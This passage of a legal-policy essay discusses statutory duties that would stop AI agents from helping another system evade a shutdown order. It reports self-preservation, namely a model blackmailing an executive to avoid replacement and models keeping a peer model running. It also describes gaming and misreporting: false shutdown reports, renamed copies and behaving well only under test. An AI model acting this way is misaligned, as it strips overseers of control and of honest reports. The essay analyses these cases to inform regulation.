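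Criminal law would still require a mental state. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest inferring one from an AI agent's instructions, its written reasoning or, eventually, a scientific examination of its inner workings. A legislature could instead write separate offences for AI agents without this requirement, which O'Keefe and colleagues mark with an asterisk, as in "deceptive business practice*", to distinguish them from the human crimes. An AI agent would commit such an offence by doing the forbidden act when a reasonable person with the same information would have expected harm. The offence could justify a civil penalty against P or X, but not imprisoning an employee who believed that B had stopped.

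### Drafting a duty not to help another system escape

"Follow the law" is too general to decide V's case, because no law yet forbids what A did. A specific duty might read:

> An AI agent that has notice of a stop order from an authorised person must not keep the system running or hide that it is running. If the AI agent does not carry out a stop order assigned to it, it must say so without delay.

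The main difficulty is deciding who counts as an "authorised person". Q deployed B and P owns the servers, so both should qualify, as should a court or a regulator acting within its powers. Y should qualify only if its contract with Q lets it switch B off. The contract between P and Q could name the people who may give the order, so that A would not have to work out who has authority at each company.

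The statute must also define "notice". O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, as one possible rule, that an AI agent "knows" whatever information it received while running. This is easy to prove from a log, but it treats an agent that misread the information the same as one that lied about it. The choice of test can change the result, depending on why A left B running.

| Test for breach | A was protecting B | A was guarding a customer's data | A misread a status message |
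|---|---|---|---|
| A intended B to keep running | Breach | Breach | No breach |
| A had received information showing that B was running | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| A competent technician with the same information would have realised that B was running | Breach | Breach | Depends on how clear the message was |

The technician test seems best for compensation because it does not require a court to discover A's motives and it excuses mistakes that a careful human would also have made. Under any of the tests, the statute should not require A to have known about V, because an AI agent that manages servers will rarely know whom another company's software might hurt.

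When somebody has given A the job of stopping B, A should be in breach if it neither does so nor says anything, because P is likely to assume that the job is done. An open refusal should satisfy the duty, provided that A does not then obstruct the people who try to stop B. P can act on a refusal within minutes. If the law punished refusals as severely as lies, developers would have less reason to train models to refuse openly.

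It is harder to decide whether A must report B when nobody has asked A to stop it. If 1,000 AI agents ran on P's servers and each sent one mistaken alarm a week, P's staff would receive more than 140 a day. The duty should therefore cover only an AI agent that has notice of the stop order and finds the system still running. It should report to its own operator, who can check before warning anyone else. This does not help if the operator is hiding B, but an AI agent that wrote to the police based on its own reading of a log would sometimes accuse innocent people and disclose customers' secrets.

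### Impostors, emergencies and conflicting orders

Suppose a criminal pretends to be Q and orders A to stop B, which is screening Q's payments for fraud. A has no duty to obey, because the order doesn't come from an authorised person. But A cannot always tell whether an order is genuine. If a rule punished either every wrongful refusal or every wrongful stop, but not both, A would obey all such orders or none of them, depending on which mistake was punished.

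The law could require A to pause B while a human checks whether a stop order is genuine. Suppose an unnecessary pause costs Q $1,000 an hour and, as in the negligence example, one in 50 systems left running causes a $10 million loss over three days. Ignoring a genuine order then costs an average of about $2,800 an hour, so pausing is cheaper whenever the chance that the order is genuine exceeds about 26%. Criminals would learn to exploit this rule by forging stop orders, so the law would have to require stronger proof after repeated forgeries. It should also require stronger proof for a message that cancels a stop order, because a forged cancellation would leave a dangerous system running.

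Suppose that B monitors patients and that stopping it could kill one of them. A should be able to delay the shutdown, but only for as long as a human needs to take over. It should have to report the delay and the reason at once, and no emergency should excuse a false report. Without the reporting condition, agents could use the exception to avoid the duty altogether. If nobody answers the report, A should keep B running and keep trying to reach someone.

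Conflicting orders are harder still, for example if one manager at Q orders B to stop while another tells A to keep it running. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) raises the related question of who is in command when several AI agents deployed by one organisation act in conflict. Under the paper's own approach, AI systems would remain legal objects, each listed in a register that links it to an identified person or company. Software would check a system's authority, including whether it had been revoked, each time the system acted. A could then see which manager had authority over B, if Q had kept the register up to date.

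If both do, a stop order should prevail until someone senior to them decides, unless the exception for danger to life applies. A pause is usually easier to reverse than the damage a running system may do. P can stop B even if a court has told P to preserve B's records, because stopping B doesn't require deleting anything.

Even a well-drafted rule could work badly if every AI agent applied it perfectly. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes the concern that automated compliance would give force to rules that people rarely enforce and that legislators never expected anyone to apply so strictly. A human technician who received a strange stop order would probably call someone before acting on it, and the duty should allow A to do the same.

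### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that, despite its name, imposes no duty on the AI agent. It asks whether the developer built in certain safeguards:

- confirmation from a human before any high-risk action
- sources and levels of uncertainty shown with any recommendation a person might rely on
- regular checks that the AI agent is still pursuing the user's goals
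- tamper-evident logs

Yao points out that coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex already ask permission before some technical steps. They do not necessarily ask at legally important moments, such as when an action could harm an outsider.

The confirmation step might not have caught A, because it applies when an AI agent plans to act, and A may have done nothing. The regular checks are more promising because one could compare P's order with B's actual status. Showing sources would also help if A had to attach the server's response to its report instead of just writing that B had stopped. If X had left these safeguards out, V could argue that X was careless without having to show that A had broken any duty. P might bear a larger share of the fault if it had knowingly let A work without confirmations, though Yao would not let a blanket waiver excuse a design that allows legally serious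 acts without a further check.

Other scholars do measure the AI system's conduct. Lawfare reports a proposal by Diamantis under which an AI system behaves unreasonably if it causes injury more often than all actors, human and AI, who do the same kind of work. In the product liability example, A's customers ordered 20,000 shutdowns a year, and four of them, or one in 5,000, led to serious damage. If the rate for everyone who shuts down servers were one in 8,000, A would fail the test. V could prove this with statistics, without looking inside the model. But the test gets weaker as more firms use A. If every hosting firm used it, the general rate would be A's own rate, and A would pass however badly it performed.

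### Giving AI systems a reason to comply

People comply with duties partly because they fear the penalty. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein would give AI systems something to lose. According to Lawfare, they argue that secure property rights would let AI systems with their own goals trade with humans, so that both sides would gain more from cooperation than conflict. Their proposal goes much further than law-following AI, because it gives AI systems rights as well as duties.

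*AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) relies on experiments in which Anthropic put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. When Claude Opus 4 learned that an executive planned to replace it with a model with different goals, it tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Without such a threat or a conflict of goals, the models almost never misbehaved. Salib concludes that AI systems respond to incentives, so the law should give them incentives directly. The scenarios left the models few other options, and newer models have replaced those tested.

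The argument is weaker for the example because the blackmailing models were protecting themselves, while A faced no threat. Like A, the model tested in the peer-preservation experiments kept another model running. A right to own money would give A a reason to report honestly only if A cared about money more than about whatever led it to leave B running. If A left B running because it misread a message, no incentive would have changed what it did.

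Gabriel Weil, who also proposed the punitive damages for near misses, has drafted a less radical scheme, described in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025). A human counterparty would sign an enforceable contract with trusted intermediaries and pay them if the AI agent performed as agreed. The intermediaries would promise the AI agent to pass on the benefit in whatever form it had requested. The AI agent would need no rights, but it would have to trust the intermediaries because their promise to it would not be legally enforceable.

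### Would legal status shield the companies?

According to Lawfare, workshop participants repeatedly worried that treating AI agents as legal actors would draw attention away from the companies that build them. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that treating agents this way more accurately describes what those companies do, which is to create and direct a new kind of actor. They say the companies should have to make sure these actors obey the law.

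Whether the worry is justified depends on who pays. Hernandez Delgado finds models for legal actors in British authorised unit trusts and in certain Spanish entities, such as investment funds. Both can bear duties and hold their own assets without being legal persons. An AI agent could similarly have a fund from which victims would collect. These examples show that the law can set money aside without creating a person, but because human managers make a trust's decisions, they do not show that software can break a duty.

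One feature Hernandez Delgado looks for in a model is that the people connected with the entity are not automatically liable, which is what critics fear. If the law made a $2 million fund behind A the only source of compensation, V would lose $8 million. The fund would help V if V could collect from it first and then pursue P, X and the others as before. A statute that created legal actors should therefore say that it does not reduce anyone else's liability.

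State bans on AI personhood may be another obstacle. Idaho bars legal personhood for AI, animals and inanimate objects, and Utah forbids government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood. A duty without rights is probably compatible with both bans, since O'Keefe and colleagues take a legal person to have both rights and duties. An opponent could answer that a state that imposes duties on A already partly treats it as a person. Tennessee defines "person" more narrowly, so a duty there on "any person" would not bind A, and the statute would have to mention AI agents expressly.

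The halfway position also faces an objection of principle. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, find that the law classifies AI systems as objects wherever it has ruled on their status. They quote a New York judge who wrote in a case about chimpanzees that there is no "in-between" position of personhood for establishing rights. They expect the division between persons and objects to produce increasingly strained rulings as some AI systems become more autonomous. Some at the workshop likewise thought that duties without rights would be unworkable, because a fair hearing might require a lawyer and an appeal. Lawfare agrees that some rights may be necessary. They hardly seem necessary in V's case, because the money at stake is P's and P has its own lawyers.

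A legislature could avoid the dispute by judging A's conduct without giving A any legal status. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt 2026) notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already refer to model conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. A 2025 Rhode Island bill cited by O'Keefe and colleagues would go further, making developers of certain models strictly liable for some harms to outsiders if the model did something that would be a tort or a crime by an adult of sound mind. Even that might not cover A, because a human technician who made a false report to P and Q would not automatically have wronged V. But a statute could make it a wrong for one AI system to help another escape, and require the company to pay for any breach. That would give V nearly everything that legal actorship offers, without conflicting with Idaho's and Utah's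 laws against AI personhood.

### Can developers train and verify compliance?

To be sure of selling a compliant A, X must know how to train one and how to check that it has succeeded. A's understanding of the law is no longer the main obstacle. According to Lawfare, OpenAI's o3 was earning A+ grades on law school exams in 2025. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that AI agents will not follow the law by default, and suggest that the law should require them to pass an evaluation before deployment in high-stakes settings.

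Hernandez Delgado doubts that passing a test would prove much, because a model may recognise the test, behave well, and act differently once supervision weakens. She calls this "performative compliance". She also objects that O'Keefe and colleagues give no technical reason to think that training a model to follow the law is easier than training it to follow any other values.

A model trained to follow the letter of a rule may also defeat its purpose. For example, A could stop B but start a copy under another name, or truthfully report that it had "sent the shutdown command" while B kept running. To understand why both are wrong, a model would need the kind of judgement about purposes that law-following was supposed to make unnecessary. A narrow duty reduces this problem, because a tester can more easily check whether a system and its copies have stopped than whether an AI agent respects the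 law in general.

The evidence in that 2025 critique is old, but experiments from 2026 support its main point. A regulator who had certified GPT 5.2 because it behaved well in Rivasseau's evidence-deletion test would have had no warning of its peer-preservation.

X could test whether A meets the narrow duty, but it would take many tests. To be 95% confident that A misreports fewer than one shutdown in 1,000, X would need about 3,000 test shutdowns without a single false report. That confidence would be justified only if A behaved the same way in tests as at work. According to Salib, models in the blackmail experiments misbehaved less when they suspected that the situation was not real.

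Hernandez Delgado therefore recommends continued monitoring and limits on what AI agents can do, as well as better tests. For A, the most useful monitoring is the independent check on every real shutdown, because it works whether or not A thinks someone is watching. The law should not let X escape liability merely because A passed an official test. Such a defence would reward X for training A to pass the test, and V would bear the loss when A behaved differently on P's servers.
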